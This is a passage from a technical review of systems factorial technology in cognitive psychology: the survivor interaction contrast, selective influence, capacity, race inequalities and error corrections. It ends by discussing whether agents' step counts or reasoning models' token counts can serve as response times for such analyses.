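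For example, suppose a person responds to a single face by time t on 50% of trials. With four faces, the AND baseline predicts 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If the person looks at only one of the four, the figure is still 50%, and C is 4 log 0.5 / log 0.5 = 4. Fitousi cites simulations in which accurate averaging of small groups required every face, but also notes that in most earlier studies the faces were regular enough for people to sample only some of them. Super capacity is evidence of pooling only if people used every face.

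### Agreement between people and tasks

Only some of these experiments had enough trials to test each person's SIC well. The table shows how large D must be for a rise or dip to be significant at the 5% level under the 2010 test. The earliest experiments were run before that test existed.

| Experiment | People | Trials in each condition | D needed | SIC results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory search, 2004 | 5, at two delays | 300 to 400 | 0.12 to 0.14 | 5 serial AND and 5 parallel AND |
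| Separable dimensions, 2008 | 7 | 372 | 0.13 | 5 serial AND and 2 parallel AND |
| Integral dimensions, 2008 | 8 | 372 | 0.13 | 7 coactive and 1 unclear |
| Stroop detection, 2010 | 5 | 400 | 0.12 | Parallel OR for RED in red, serial AND for GREEN in green |
| Grouped squares, 2024 | 55 | 36 | 0.41 | Mostly flat, with 8 rises and 2 dips |

With several hundred trials in each condition, most people's curves resembled one of the five signatures, though often imperfectly. In 2008, for example, three of the five serial curves for separable dimensions seemed to have slightly more area above zero than below it. Researchers often settled such cases with the MIC or the logic of the task.

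People differ least in simple detection and most in memory search and classification, where two people doing the same task can get different diagnoses. A group average can therefore fail to describe anyone in the group, as it would have in 2004. But different diagnoses for two people are good evidence of different architectures only if their curves or MICs also differ by more than chance would allow.

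Researchers rarely have independent evidence of how a person combines two sources of information. In an AND task, accurate responses show that people used both sources, which gives a check on the stopping rule. For architecture, the closest check is the contrast between integral and separable dimensions, which Fifić and colleagues tested in 2008 and the 2013 classification experiment extended, but it only predicts whether processing is coactive. None of these experiments had independent evidence of whether a particular person was working in series or in parallel.

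## When the assumptions fail: repairs and disputes, 2003 to 2025

A diagnosis from the SIC is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it, unless independent evidence supports it. The most important assumption is selective influence. The method also assumes that the channels do not change each other's speed, that people make almost no errors, and that each person keeps to one architecture and stopping rule throughout the experiment.

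### Defining selective influence

In 2003 Ehtibar Dzhafarov gave a definition of selective influence that allows the channels to be correlated. If α is the brightness of the left light and β is the brightness of the right, the durations of channels A and B must satisfy

A = f(α, R) and B = g(β, R)

R is the common random source from the proof for dependent channels, and its distribution has to be the same in all four conditions. The formula for A does not include the right light's brightness, and the formula for B does not include the left light's.

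Selective influence implies marginal selectivity, which means that the distribution of A's durations is the same whether the right light is bright or dim, and likewise for B and the left light. But marginal selectivity does not guarantee selective influence. In the earlier example, the channels violated selective influence by moving in step in three conditions and in opposite directions in LL. Less extreme patterns can violate it too.

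Suppose we could time each channel and label every duration "short" or "long" relative to the median for that channel and brightness. Half of each channel's durations are then short in every condition, so the labels satisfy marginal selectivity. Suppose also that the two channels' labels match on 80% of trials in HH, HL and LH, but only 20% in LL.

If a common source R existed, its value on any trial would fix four labels, one for each channel at each brightness, although the experimenter could see only two of them. If dim A matches bright B, bright B matches bright A, and bright A matches dim B, then dim A must match dim B. A mismatch in LL therefore requires a mismatch in at least one of the other three pairs. Each of those pairs mismatches on 20% of trials, so LL can mismatch on at most 60%. It actually mismatches on 80%, which rules out selective influence.

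The linear feasibility test, which Dzhafarov and Kujala published in 2010, applies this reasoning to any number of categories. A computer looks for nonnegative probabilities, one for each combination of the four hidden values (16 in the example), that reproduce how often each pair occurred in each of the four conditions. If no such probabilities exist, selective influence fails.

The test can detect violations that Landau's inequality misses. With ρ for the correlation between the channels in each condition, that inequality is

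|ρ_HH ρ_HL − ρ_LH ρ_LL| ≤ √(1 − ρ_HH²) √(1 − ρ_HL²) + √(1 − ρ_LH²) √(1 − ρ_LL²)

In the example, the correlation is 0.6 in three conditions and −0.6 in LL. The left side is 0.72 and the right side is 1.28, so the inequality holds even though no common source R exists.

Zhang and Dzhafarov treat selective influence as a special case of contextuality, a subject that began in quantum theory. Physicists call marginal selectivity the "no-signaling condition".

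### The trackball experiments

The linear feasibility test needs pairs of durations, which an experimenter who records only a button press does not have. Zhang, Yang and Kujala (2018), in *Testing Selective Influence Directly Using Trackball Movement Tasks*, used a task that provides more information than a button press. Participants saw a reference picture and a test picture side by side, and turned a trackball until the two matched. In some experiments they matched the position of a dot inside a circle, and in others the shape of a flower-like curve. The reference picture and the participant's final setting were each defined by two numbers.

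Twenty-one people took part in several sessions of hundreds of trials each, with no time pressure. They had to adjust both numbers, so an OR rule could not produce a match. The researchers therefore knew that a diagnosis of serial OR or parallel OR would be wrong.

Zhang and colleagues applied the linear feasibility test to the final settings and the SIC to the response times. When the data passed the test and the four survivor functions were in the right order, the diagnosis was parallel AND or coactive, both consistent with the task. The path of the trackball on each trial supported this diagnosis. When they relied on the order of the survivor functions alone, the SIC could indicate parallel OR, which the task ruled out.

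The test is less direct than the paper's title suggests, because it used the final settings rather than the time spent adjusting each number. A person's horizontal setting might depend only on the horizontal target, while the time spent on it also depended on how hard the vertical target was. The recorded paths are more useful because they show whether the two numbers changed together or in turn. The button-press experiments had no such evidence about individuals. But the paths record how people moved the trackball, which may differ from how they took in the two features of the picture.

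### Why the right order is not enough

If selective influence holds, stochastic dominance puts the four survivor functions in order, but they can also be in order when selective influence fails. The earlier parallel AND system responds after 300 ms in HH, 400 ms in LH and 500 ms in both HL and LL, so its SIC only dips.

Suppose each channel takes an extra 200 ms when both lights are dim, perhaps because the person can barely make out such displays. The LL response then comes at 700 ms instead of 500. HH is still fastest and LL slowest, with LH and HL between them, so the data would pass every order check. But the SIC is now −1 from 300 to 400 ms and +1 from 500 to 700 ms, and the MIC is +100 ms. A researcher would therefore diagnose coactive processing, although the system does not pool the channels' activity.

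### Channels that help or slow each other

*Parametric supplements to systems factorial analysis* (Cox and Criss, 2019) explains that selective influence can fail because the experimenter's stimuli do not separate the two sources, or because the participant's channels interact during processing. Better stimuli can fix only the first problem.

In *Nice Guys Finish Fast and Bad Guys Finish Last* (2011), Eidels, Houpt and colleagues explored how interactions between parallel channels affect the SIC. They used models in which each channel moves through discrete states and models in which activation changes continuously. In both, one channel could speed up or slow down the other.

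In a simpler example of the problem, each channel needs 1,200 units of evidence to finish. Channel A gains 4 units per millisecond when its light is bright and 2 when it is dim. For channel B, the rates are 3 and 1. When the channels help each other, each also gains evidence at half the other's rate, even after the other has finished. When they share capacity, each works at half speed until one finishes.

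| System | HH | LH | HL | LL | SIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, OR | 300 ms | 400 ms | 300 ms | 600 ms | +1 from 400 to 600 ms |
| Sharing capacity, OR | 600 ms | 800 ms | 600 ms | 1,200 ms | +1 from 800 to 1,200 ms |
| Helping, OR | 218 ms | 300 ms | 267 ms | 480 ms | −1 from 218 to 267 ms, then +1 from 300 to 480 ms |
| Separate, AND | 400 ms | 600 ms | 1,200 ms | 1,200 ms | −1 from 400 to 600 ms |
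| Sharing capacity, AND | 700 ms | 1,000 ms | 1,500 ms | 1,800 ms | −1 from 700 to 1,000 ms, then +1 from 1,500 to 1,800 ms |
| Helping, AND | 240 ms | 343 ms | 400 ms | 600 ms | −1 from 240 to 343 ms, then +1 from 400 to 600 ms |
| Coactive | 171 ms | 240 ms | 240 ms | 400 ms | −1 from 171 to 240 ms, then +1 from 240 to 400 ms |

Both helping systems have a dip followed by a larger rise, which is the coactive signature.

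Measuring capacity resolves some of these cases. Separate channels and channels that share capacity both give a positive SIC under an OR rule, but only shared capacity makes responses to two lights slower than the race model predicts (600 ms rather than 300). Channels that help each other and a serial AND system with a third process running alongside it can both produce an SIC with a dip followed by a larger rise, but the helping channels are faster than the race model predicts and the serial system is slower.

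Eidels and colleagues concluded that the SIC and capacity together allow "precise identification of the underlying system". This holds better for some pairs of systems than for others. The two measures cannot separate a serial AND system from a parallel AND system that shares capacity, because the two systems produce identical response times.

Helping channels differ from a coactive system only in degree. If each channel gains all of the other's rate instead of half, then with two bright lights both grow at 7 units per millisecond and finish at 171 ms, when the coactive system also responds. A researcher who finds a dip, a larger rise and super capacity can conclude that the sources combine somewhere before the response, but can't tell how completely.

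Cox and Criss are more cautious than Eidels and his co-authors. In their simulations, interacting parallel systems produced a wide range of SIC shapes, including some that look like those of independent channels. Others were flat, which researchers would normally take as a sign of serial OR processing. Cox and Criss agree that adding a measure of capacity helps, but looked for another way to identify the architecture.

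Low capacity does not rule out pooling either. In the face-search task, where C was mostly below 0.5, Fitousi considered only serial processing and mutual inhibition as explanations. Lentz and Townsend (2022), in *Merging the Psychophysical Function With Response Times for Auditory Detection*, propose a third, a coactive system in which the pooled signal is weaker than the sum of its inputs. If the coactive system in the table averaged the two rates instead of adding them, every response would take twice as long. The SIC would keep its coactive shape, but the HH response would come at 343 ms, later than the 300 ms that channel A takes alone.

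In continuous-flow models, a later stage begins processing the partial output of an earlier one. Because these stages overlap, the models fit neither the serial nor the parallel derivations.

### Miller's race inequality

Many researchers test for pooling without using the SIC at all. They use an inequality that Jeff Miller published in 1982, which limits how fast people can respond to two targets if the channels race under an OR rule:

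F_AB(t) ≤ F_A(t) + F_B(t)

Suppose that by 300 ms a person has responded on 20% of trials with only the left light and 15% of trials with only the right. In a race, the person can respond by 300 ms on a trial with both lights only if at least one channel has finished. The chance of that can't exceed 20% + 15% = 35%. If the person has responded by then on 40% of trials with both lights, no race between channels with these speeds can explain it.

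Lentz and colleagues describe the inequality as an upper bound for racing channels, and it holds however the channels are correlated. Independent channels would give 32%, or a C of 1. Reaching 35% would require that the two channels never both finish early on the same trial, and C would then be about 1.12. A C slightly above 1 can therefore come from an ordinary race between negatively correlated channels. The inequality is useful only for fast responses, because it cannot be violated once F_A and F_B add up to 1 or more.

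Townsend and three colleagues argued in 2020 that a violation does not imply coactive processing, although researchers have often treated it as evidence of that. The bound uses each channel's speed when only its light is on, so it assumes context invariance, meaning that a channel runs at the same speed when the other is also working. Channels that help each other break this assumption. In the table, neither channel alone would finish before 300 ms, but channels that help each other produce a response at 218 ms under an OR rule. At 250 ms, F_AB is 1 while F_A and F_B are both 0, which is the largest possible violation.

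A violation therefore rules out a race between channels that don't affect each other's speed, but either pooling or helping could still explain it. Pooling also remains possible when the inequality holds, because the averaging system pools and yet responds more slowly than channel A does alone.

Psychologists long thought they could not test context invariance, but an experimenter can do so by giving the same person an OR task and an AND task. On any trial, one channel finishes earlier and the other later. If the channels behave the same way alone, together and in both tasks, then

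F_OR(t) + F_AND(t) = F_A(t) + F_B(t)

where F_OR and F_AND are the distribution functions with both lights on in the two tasks. This holds for any correlation between parallel channels. With the figures above, the left side must add up to 35% at 300 ms. A person who has responded on 32% of trials in the OR task should have responded on 3% in the AND task. If the figures are 40% and 5%, something has changed.

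A failure of the equation is hard to interpret because the task itself could cause it. People told to wait for both lights may attend to each one differently. But if the equation holds at every time t, that is good evidence for context invariance, because different violations would otherwise have to cancel throughout the distribution.

### Errors

The 1995 theorems assume that every response occurs when one or both channels finish. If a person guesses before then, the response time doesn't show when the channels would have finished. Excluding wrong answers does not solve the problem, because the trials that go wrong may be the slow ones.

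In the coactive row of the table, suppose the LL response takes 300 ms on 70% of trials and 633 ms on the other 30%, which keeps the mean at 400 ms. The true MIC is +91 ms. If the person gives up on the slow LL trials and guesses wrongly, the remaining correct LL responses all take 300 ms and the MIC falls to about −9 ms. The SIC is negative from 171 to 240 ms and positive from 240 to 300 ms. With the MIC this close to zero, the person appears to be a serial AND processor. The one person without a clear coactive signature in the 2008 colour experiment had a similar error rate.

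Gondan derived corrections for two kinds of guessing in *Incorrect responses in the response time interaction contrast* (2019). In one kind, a guess races against the informed response, so a wrong guess at 350 ms shows only that the informed response would have come later. Gondan's correction for this kind is related to the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use for the same problem when a patient leaves a study early. The estimator counts the patient up to the moment of leaving.

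Suppose that in ten trials, the first three responses are a correct one at 300 ms, a wrong guess at 350 ms and a correct one at 400 ms. After 300 ms, nine-tenths of the informed responses are still to come. Eight trials are still running just before 400 ms, and one of them ends then, so the estimate of S(400) is 0.9 × 7/8, or about 0.79. Counting the guess as an ordinary response would give 0.7. (The example ignores lucky guesses, which a full correction has to allow for.)

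In the other kind, the person either processes the lights or guesses on each trial, never both. The correction is related to the Aalen–Johansen estimator, which estimates the probability that a particular outcome, here a correct response, has occurred by a given time. If the person processes the lights on 90% of trials in every condition and the guesses are always wrong, the contrast of these probabilities has the same shape as the true contrast but 90% of its height. If people guess more often when both lights are dim, the researcher also has to correct for the difference in guessing rates.

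A researcher must decide which kind of guessing occurred before choosing a correction. Neither guessing model covers errors in the channels themselves, such as when the left channel fails to detect its light. For these errors, Gondan proposes changing when each light comes on instead of how bright it is. A later start delays the channel without making its light harder to see, so the error rate need not change.

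Delays change the SIC predicted for some systems, though. Suppose a person always checks the left light first, taking 200 ms, and then the right, taking 300 ms. Switching on the right light 100 ms late has no effect, because the person is still checking the left one. The SIC is flat instead of having the serial AND shape, so a researcher can't reuse the old table of signatures unchanged.

In another extension, published in 2022, Little, Yang, Eidels and Townsend analyzed response times for correct and incorrect answers separately. They proved that the usual SIC signatures still hold when a response requires both channels to finish, as long as the response times keep their expected order.

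The reason is easiest to see for independent parallel channels. Under an AND rule, a correct "yes" requires both channels to be right, so among correct trials the probability of a response by time t is still the product of two distribution functions, one for each channel's correct completions. If those completions are slower with a dim light, the SIC is never positive, just as when there are no errors. Under an OR rule, either channel can produce a correct "yes" while the other is wrong, so the correct trials are a mixture and the product no longer applies.

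The expected order holds for the diffusion model, in which noisy evidence drifts towards one of two answers, but fails for some models that count discrete pieces of evidence. This result makes the SIC more credible in tasks like the classification experiments, where people had to use both dimensions and made many errors. It helps less with OR tasks.

### Changing strategy between trials

People may switch between architectures or stopping rules, especially while they are learning a task. Some of these mixtures leave no trace, but mixing serial and parallel processing under an AND rule produces an SIC that dips and then rises, along with a negative MIC.

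If a person runs both channels in parallel in an OR task, but responds to the faster one on half the trials and waits for the slower one on the rest, the SIC is flat because the parallel OR and parallel AND curves are mirror images and cancel out. The person then appears to be a serial OR processor, and no analysis of the response times could correct this diagnosis. One of the two durations is always the faster and the other the slower, so choosing between faster and slower at random gives the same distribution as choosing between left and right at random, which is what a serial OR system does when it starts with each light equally often.

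This mixture is plausible, because some people process both targets when one would be enough. It is another reason to be careful with flat curves, which small experiments already produce too easily. If the person waits for both targets on 40% of trials instead of half, the SIC has the parallel OR shape but only a fifth of its height, and few experiments could detect a curve that small.

Researchers can look for signs of switching, such as two peaks in the distribution of response times or a change between early and late sessions. In the trackball task they could inspect the path on every trial, but in most experiments they have to fit a model of the mixture, which takes more data because they don't know which process produced each trial.

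### Time outside the two channels

The parallel signatures remain when other processes, such as moving a finger, add time to the response, but variation in this extra time blurs the SIC. If the extra time is independent of the channels, each point on the observed curve is an average of the original curve over a range of earlier times. This averaging cannot make a curve negative if it never went below zero, and it leaves the total area unchanged, but it makes narrow features shallower.

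In the coactive row of the table, the dip lasts 69 ms and the rise lasts 160 ms. If the extra time varies evenly over a range of 300 ms, the dip is only about 0.23 deep, while the rise reaches about 0.53. With 100 trials per condition, the 2010 test requires a deviation of 0.245, so it would usually detect the rise but could easily miss the dip. A researcher who missed the dip would wrongly diagnose parallel OR. A range of 300 ms would be large for a button press alone, but the extra time also includes noticing that the trial has begun and anything else the factors do not affect.

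### Fitting accumulator models

Another response to these problems is to give up some of the method's generality. Cox and Criss do this by building each candidate system from linear ballistic accumulators. Each accumulator starts at a random level and rises in a straight line to a threshold, at a rate that varies from trial to trial. The model predicts both the answer and the response time, so errors can be used as data too. *Converging measures of workload capacity*, by Eidels, Donkin and colleagues, had already used the accumulators' rates to measure capacity in 2010.

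Cox and Criss give each of the two sources one accumulator for "yes" and another for "no". They consider seven arrangements:

- Nothing is pooled, with either stopping rule (two arrangements).
- Only the "yes" evidence is pooled, with either rule for "no" (two).
- Only the "no" evidence is pooled, with either rule for "yes" (two).
- Both kinds of evidence are pooled (one).

The analysis estimates, for each person, the relative probability that each arrangement describes the data best. It also pools information across the group, which makes the estimates for people with few trials somewhat more precise.

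They tried this on a memory experiment. Fifty-seven students studied pairs of pictures and later said whether two pictures had appeared together. The students could use their memory of the individual pictures and of the pairing, and the experimenters varied the strength of both by repeating pictures or pairs. The SIC could not have handled this experiment because error rates were high, each person did few trials in each condition, and repeating a pair might well have strengthened both kinds of memory.

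The best single set of estimates assigned most students to an arrangement that pools the "yes" evidence but lets either source trigger a "no". A fuller Bayesian analysis gave this arrangement an average probability of only 50% across the students, and gave 35% to one with the same stopping rule but no pooling. The data are therefore stronger evidence about the stopping rule than about pooling.

In simulations, the method identified the right arrangement with as few as three trials per person in each condition, provided there were 63 people and either most trials came from one arrangement or most people shared one. The SIC needs hundreds of trials per condition from each person. But the simulated data came from the same accumulators the analysis assumed, so they don't show how well the method would work if people's evidence built up differently.

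When the simulated people switched arrangements at random from trial to trial, the analysis wrongly favoured full pooling. The full-pooling model still explained 98% of the variance in how often they said "yes" and more than 90% of the variance in mean response times, so its good fit did not reveal the error.

The analysis also leaves out serial systems, so it can't detect serial processing. Its version of pooling differs from the one in the 1995 theory. Cox and Criss double the threshold when they add two sources, which is equivalent to averaging them. Pooling then makes the evidence more reliable but does not speed up processing the way summing the sources against a fixed threshold does, so two researchers could both report "coactive" processing and mean different systems.

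Any joint model of choices and response times can be written as a race with fixed growth curves and random thresholds, which is the starting point of the talk *Selective influence and coactivity in accumulator models examined through the Grice representation*. A race model's fit to some data is therefore weak evidence for racing accumulators. A fitted model is informative because of its specific assumptions about rates and starting points, which are also the assumptions most likely to be wrong.

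Cox and Criss present their method as a supplement to the SIC and recommend checking its results in other ways. When people make few errors and can do hundreds of trials, the SIC is the better starting point because it does not depend on a particular model of how evidence accumulates. When data are sparse and errors are common, a fitted model may be the only option, but its conclusions hold only relative to the systems the researcher included.

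### Coactive systems after 2025

The SIC depends most on such accounts when the system is coactive. Townsend and Houpt's 2025 paper covers the linear ballistic accumulator, Poisson processes with changing rates, and a new stochastic process that they call "bare bones".

With straight-line growth, the SIC still has its usual dip and larger rise, but rates that change during a trial can alter their relative sizes. Suppose the coactive system in the table speeds up fivefold after 200 ms, whatever the brightness of the lights. The HH response still comes at 171 ms, but LH and HL now come at 208 ms and LL at 240 ms. The SIC's dip lasts 37 ms and its rise 32 ms. The MIC is therefore −5 ms, close enough to zero that a researcher would probably diagnose serial AND.

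Multiplying every rate by the same factor, which can vary during the trial, is like making a clock run faster or slower at different times. It can stretch or squeeze parts of the SIC but can't reverse their order, so the dip still comes before the rise. The relative size of the two parts, which researchers use to separate coactive from serial AND processing, depends on how the rates change during the trial.

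## From people to machines: what can serve as an artificial system's response time

Applying the SIC to an artificial system requires a response time, but many neural networks do not provide a useful one. A network with a fixed number of layers does the same number of operations for every input, however hard the input is, so making one source of information harder to read would not change the running time.

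A language model runs its network once for each token (a word or part of a word) that it writes, so a very short answer takes about the same time whatever the question. *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models* timed six models on multiple-choice questions about oral surgery. GPT-4o's median response time was 0.2 seconds for both right and wrong answers, and the middle half of its times all rounded to 0.2. OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Its median was 2.0 seconds for right answers and 2.5 for wrong ones.

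One substitute is to calculate a time from the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* used Hick's law, which states that people's response times increase linearly with the entropy of their responses, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. Entropies from the model Centaur helped to predict nearly four million human response times. But entropy summarizes the choice probabilities and doesn't measure when any process inside Centaur finished. The SIC requires a system whose own decision time can vary.

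### Steps before an agent commits

An agent that acts step by step can vary how long it takes to respond if one of its options is to wait. In *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026) trained such agents on a task that researchers often give to monkeys. The agent watches a patch of noisy dots and judges whether they are drifting left or right. At each step it chooses "left", "right" or "wait", and its response time is the number of steps before it stops waiting.

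The experimenters controlled the difficulty through the coherence of the dots, the probability that each dot moves in the common direction instead of reappearing at random. As in monkeys and people, higher coherence made the agents faster and more accurate. Agents trained with a higher discount rate, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps with each step of delay, lost less of a reward's value by waiting and were slower and more accurate.

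The agents averaged 93.3% correct. A hand-built model that used only one step of motion reached at most 80.3%, so the agents must have used more than one step. Their networks had a recurrent layer, which carries information from one step to the next. In about 73% of that layer's units, activity built up at a rate that depended on coherence, and some units reached a threshold level just before the response. Wispinski and colleagues concluded that the agents were accumulating evidence.

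They also trained agents without the recurrent layer. These agents learned faster, and their choices and response times depended on coherence in much the same way. But their internal activity suggested that they waited for a single extreme sample and responded to that. This strategy can exceed 80.3% because the agent responds to a clear sample instead of the first one it sees.

Esmaily, Moran and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential sampling without comparison to boundary through model-free reinforcement learning*, found the same ambiguity in a much simpler agent. It keeps a running total of the evidence and learns a table of each action's value at each total. It gains 20 points for a correct answer, loses 50 for a wrong one and loses 1 for each wait. The agent had no built-in threshold, but after training it usually responded when its total reached about 20 in either direction. Its accuracy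 and mean response times closely followed the formulas for a system with a fixed threshold.

When they replaced the running total with only the latest sample, the agent at first performed near chance. With a stronger signal, it again produced the usual accuracy and response-time curves, although it responded more slowly than the accumulating agent. Both teams therefore found that curves relating speed and accuracy to difficulty do not show whether an agent accumulates evidence.

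The SIC would not show whether a system accumulates evidence over time either. Suppose an agent adds up its current samples from two sources and responds when the sum exceeds 3, with no memory of earlier steps. Each source contributes 1 on average at level H and 0.5 at level L, and the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 1. The chance of responding at any step is then about 15.9% in HH, 6.7% in LH and HL, and 2.3% in LL. The SIC is negative for the first 11 steps and positive after that, and the MIC is about +20 steps. This is the coactive signature, although the agent pools its sources without accumulating anything over time.

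Changing rewards is a risky way to manipulate the speed of one channel in an agent like this. When Esmaily and colleagues raised the penalty for waiting from 1 to 2, the agent became faster and less accurate. Any change in reward that affects how long the agent waits could change the timing of both channels and violate selective influence.

The experimenter also has to know where the variation in response times comes from. When Wispinski and colleagues tested their agents, the agents took the most probable action at every step, so the same sequence of dots would produce the same response time. To get a distribution, they needed new random dots on each trial. Esmaily's agent chose its actions partly at random, which added a second source of variation.

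Some agents can also spend time planning. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, an agent moving towards a goal can perform rollouts, which are imagined sequences of actions, before it acts. The paper uses the number of rollouts as the agent's thinking time and compares it with how long people paused.

### Samples to a decision

Van Valkenhoef, Schuman and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional signatures of computation*, compared whole distributions of response times from people and models. People searched for a small emoticon, seven pixels by seven, in a field of random black and white pixels. The field had between 400 and nearly 320,000 possible locations. Three models did a version of the same search:

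- A random sampler takes noisy samples from locations chosen at random until it is confident of the target's location.
- A guided sampler does the same but always samples the location that currently seems most likely.
- A spiking neural network looks at one region at a time, checks again if something there resembles the target, and does not remember where it has looked.

Mean search time rose roughly linearly with field size for all three models and for the one person who did enough trials (1,398) to plot in detail. The slopes differed, but they couldn't be used to choose between the models because nobody can say how many seconds one model step corresponds to.

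The distributions were more informative. Van Valkenhoef and colleagues divided each time by the number of locations, then scaled each model's times to best match each person's, so only the shape of the distribution affected how well a model fit. Across the other 93 participants, the spiking network fit best and the random sampler worst.

This is model comparison rather than a factorial test, because the experimenters did not speed up or slow down two processes separately. They could therefore only rank the three models they had built. They acknowledge that different mechanisms can produce similar distributions, and that one system might use several mechanisms.

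The ranking also depends on what counts as a step. For the two samplers, each sample was one step, even though the model also updated a map of the whole field and (in the guided version) searched it for the best location. For the spiking network, each look was one step, and checking a suspected target added an amount that grew with the size of the field. A different way of counting could change the shapes of the distributions and any SIC calculated from step counts.

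### Reasoning tokens

For a reasoning model, the obvious measure is the number of tokens it writes before its answer. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda et al., 2025) compared this count with people's response times. The researchers did not use the model's running time because it depends more on the hardware than on the difficulty of the problem, as MIT News explains in *The cost of thinking*.

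The published version covers seven tasks, including arithmetic, syllogisms and puzzles with coloured grids. The model DeepSeek-R1 generated more tokens on problems that took people longer. *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) reports correlations from 0.34 to 0.89. The types of task that took people longer also took the model more tokens, with arithmetic requiring the least of both and the grid puzzles the most.

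Davidson tested whether this extends to questions without a right answer. In each of 15 trials, 1,854 people saw two invented social media posts and chose the one more likely to break a hate-speech policy. The choice is harder when both posts contain the same slur, because the slur doesn't help tell them apart. People took 31% longer on these pairs, and six reasoning models wrote 51% to 306% more tokens.

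The correlation between human times and token counts was 0.15 to 0.19 for single decisions, and 0.85 to 0.93 when Davidson averaged the decisions for each combination of slurs. Averaging removes the variation between people and between trials, which is fine for measuring difficulty. But the SIC is calculated from the distribution of single trials, so a high correlation between averages is not evidence that the distributions are alike.

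In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) asked 120 people to pick the better of two explanations for a pair of events. Longer questions take longer to read, so Arthur controlled for length. The remaining correlations between human and model thinking effort were between 0.23 and 0.55 for seven reasoning models, and 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model told to think step by step. The difference between DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, was not significant.

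Arthur's main analysis used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next token. The same question should then produce the same text every time, so it gives a single count rather than a distribution. Arthur also let three models choose their tokens partly at random and ran each question 10 or 25 times. Averaging the runs raised one model's correlation from 0.41 to 0.55.

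Estimating an SIC would require this kind of random sampling and many more runs. In the earlier exponential example of a parallel OR system, the 2010 test required about 1,900 trials in each condition. Few people could complete that many, but a researcher can run a model 7,600 times across the four conditions with no fatigue or learning from one run to the next.

### Why a correlation does not reveal the mechanism

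Token counts and human times can be closely correlated even if the two systems have different architectures. For example, on four problems with two parts each, one system might work through the parts serially while the other works on both in parallel and waits for the slower one to finish.

| Time needed for the two parts | Serial AND | Parallel AND |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 200 ms | 300 ms | 200 ms |
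| 200 and 300 ms | 500 ms | 300 ms |
| 300 and 500 ms | 800 ms | 500 ms |
| 500 and 600 ms | 1,100 ms | 600 ms |

The correlation between the last two columns is high (0.99) because harder problems take longer in both systems, which would be true of almost any sensible architecture.

People and models can agree on which problems are hard but differ in how they work on them. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed de Varda's data and compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem. On the grid puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, perhaps because some people gave up early. The models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones.

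Each model tried each puzzle only once, so Wang had to compare different models on the same puzzle rather than repeated attempts by one model. The contrast between people and models was less clear on a relational-reasoning task, where separate analyses showed that both groups spent longer on successful attempts than on failed ones. The grid puzzles are still a good example of people and models sharing an order of difficulty but persisting differently.

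Other critics have questioned what the tokens measure. Wang cites work by Vankov and colleagues in which increasing the models' reasoning effort had little effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that changing the reasoning budget did not change how well the models matched people. Another objection is that models learned from examples in which harder problems had longer solutions. Davidson replies that many models are also trained with rewards for correct answers, and that the moderation task had no correct answers to learn from. De Varda and colleagues defend the correlation as a fact about behaviour and leave open what algorithm underlies it.

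#### Computation that leaves no tokens

A model can also do useful work without writing it down. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) had a model skip its written reasoning and make several attempts at each problem, with an automatic checker to identify a correct one. The model solved 36.4% of a set of formal mathematics problems this way, using about 190,000 tokens in total, compared with 34.8% and about 744,000 tokens when it wrote out its full reasoning and made one attempt at each problem. The extra attempts and the checker contributed to this result, so it does not show that the written reasoning was useless. But the number of tokens is a poor guide to how much computation the problems required.

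Arthur cites two more extreme cases. On some tasks, meaningless filler tokens can replace written reasoning, and some models can reason through internal states without producing any text.

A model writes its tokens one at a time, but each pass through the network can process many parts of the prompt at once. A model might combine two sources of information in a single pass and then write a paragraph about each. The token count would include the lengths of both paragraphs, so the SIC could suggest a serial architecture even though the decision was not serial.

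### What a distorted clock preserves

Steps, samples and tokens are all imperfect clocks, but a clock does not have to be accurate to be useful. Suppose the observed count U is a strictly increasing function g of the true time T, so that U = g(T), and the function is the same in all four conditions. The count exceeds u exactly when the true time exceeds g⁻¹(u), the moment at which the clock reads u. Each observed survivor function is therefore the true one read at that moment, and

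SIC_observed(u) = SIC_true(g⁻¹(u))

The distortion moves the points of the curve left or right but leaves their heights unchanged. A curve that never goes below zero stays at or above zero, a flat curve stays flat, and a dip that comes before a rise still comes before it. The highest and lowest points keep their values, so D⁺ and D⁻ in the 2010 test stay the same.

The areas do change, because g stretches some parts of the curve more than others. If g is smooth,

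MIC_observed = ∫ SIC_true(t) g′(t) dt

where g′(t) is the speed of the clock at time t. The table applies two clocks to the response times from the worked example of 1995. One speeds up, with a reading of t²/1,000. The other slows down, with a reading of 1,000 − 100,000/t. (The second reading is negative before 100 ms, but no response comes that early.)

| Combination | Sign of the SIC | MIC, true time | MIC, clock that speeds up | MIC, clock that slows down |
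|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel OR | Positive | +100 | +70 | +83 |
| Parallel AND | Negative | −100 | −70 | −83 |
| Serial OR, A first | Flat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Serial AND | Negative, then positive | 0 | +80 | −25 |
| Coactive | Negative, then positive | +91 | +74 | 0 |

The two parallel systems and the serial OR system are still recognizable. But the clock that speeds up gives the serial AND system a positive MIC, so it looks coactive. The clock that slows down gives the coactive system an MIC of zero, so it looks like serial AND. A researcher who doesn't know the form of the distortion therefore can't use the MIC to tell the serial AND and coactive systems apart.

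Taking logarithms can create this problem even when response times are measured perfectly. Wang, Davidson and Arthur all took logarithms of their token counts. The serial AND system responds after 500, 700, 700 and 900 ms. These times are additive, but the contrast of their natural logarithms is −0.085. Logarithms are useful for reducing the influence of very long responses, but an MIC calculated from them does not test whether the original times are additive.

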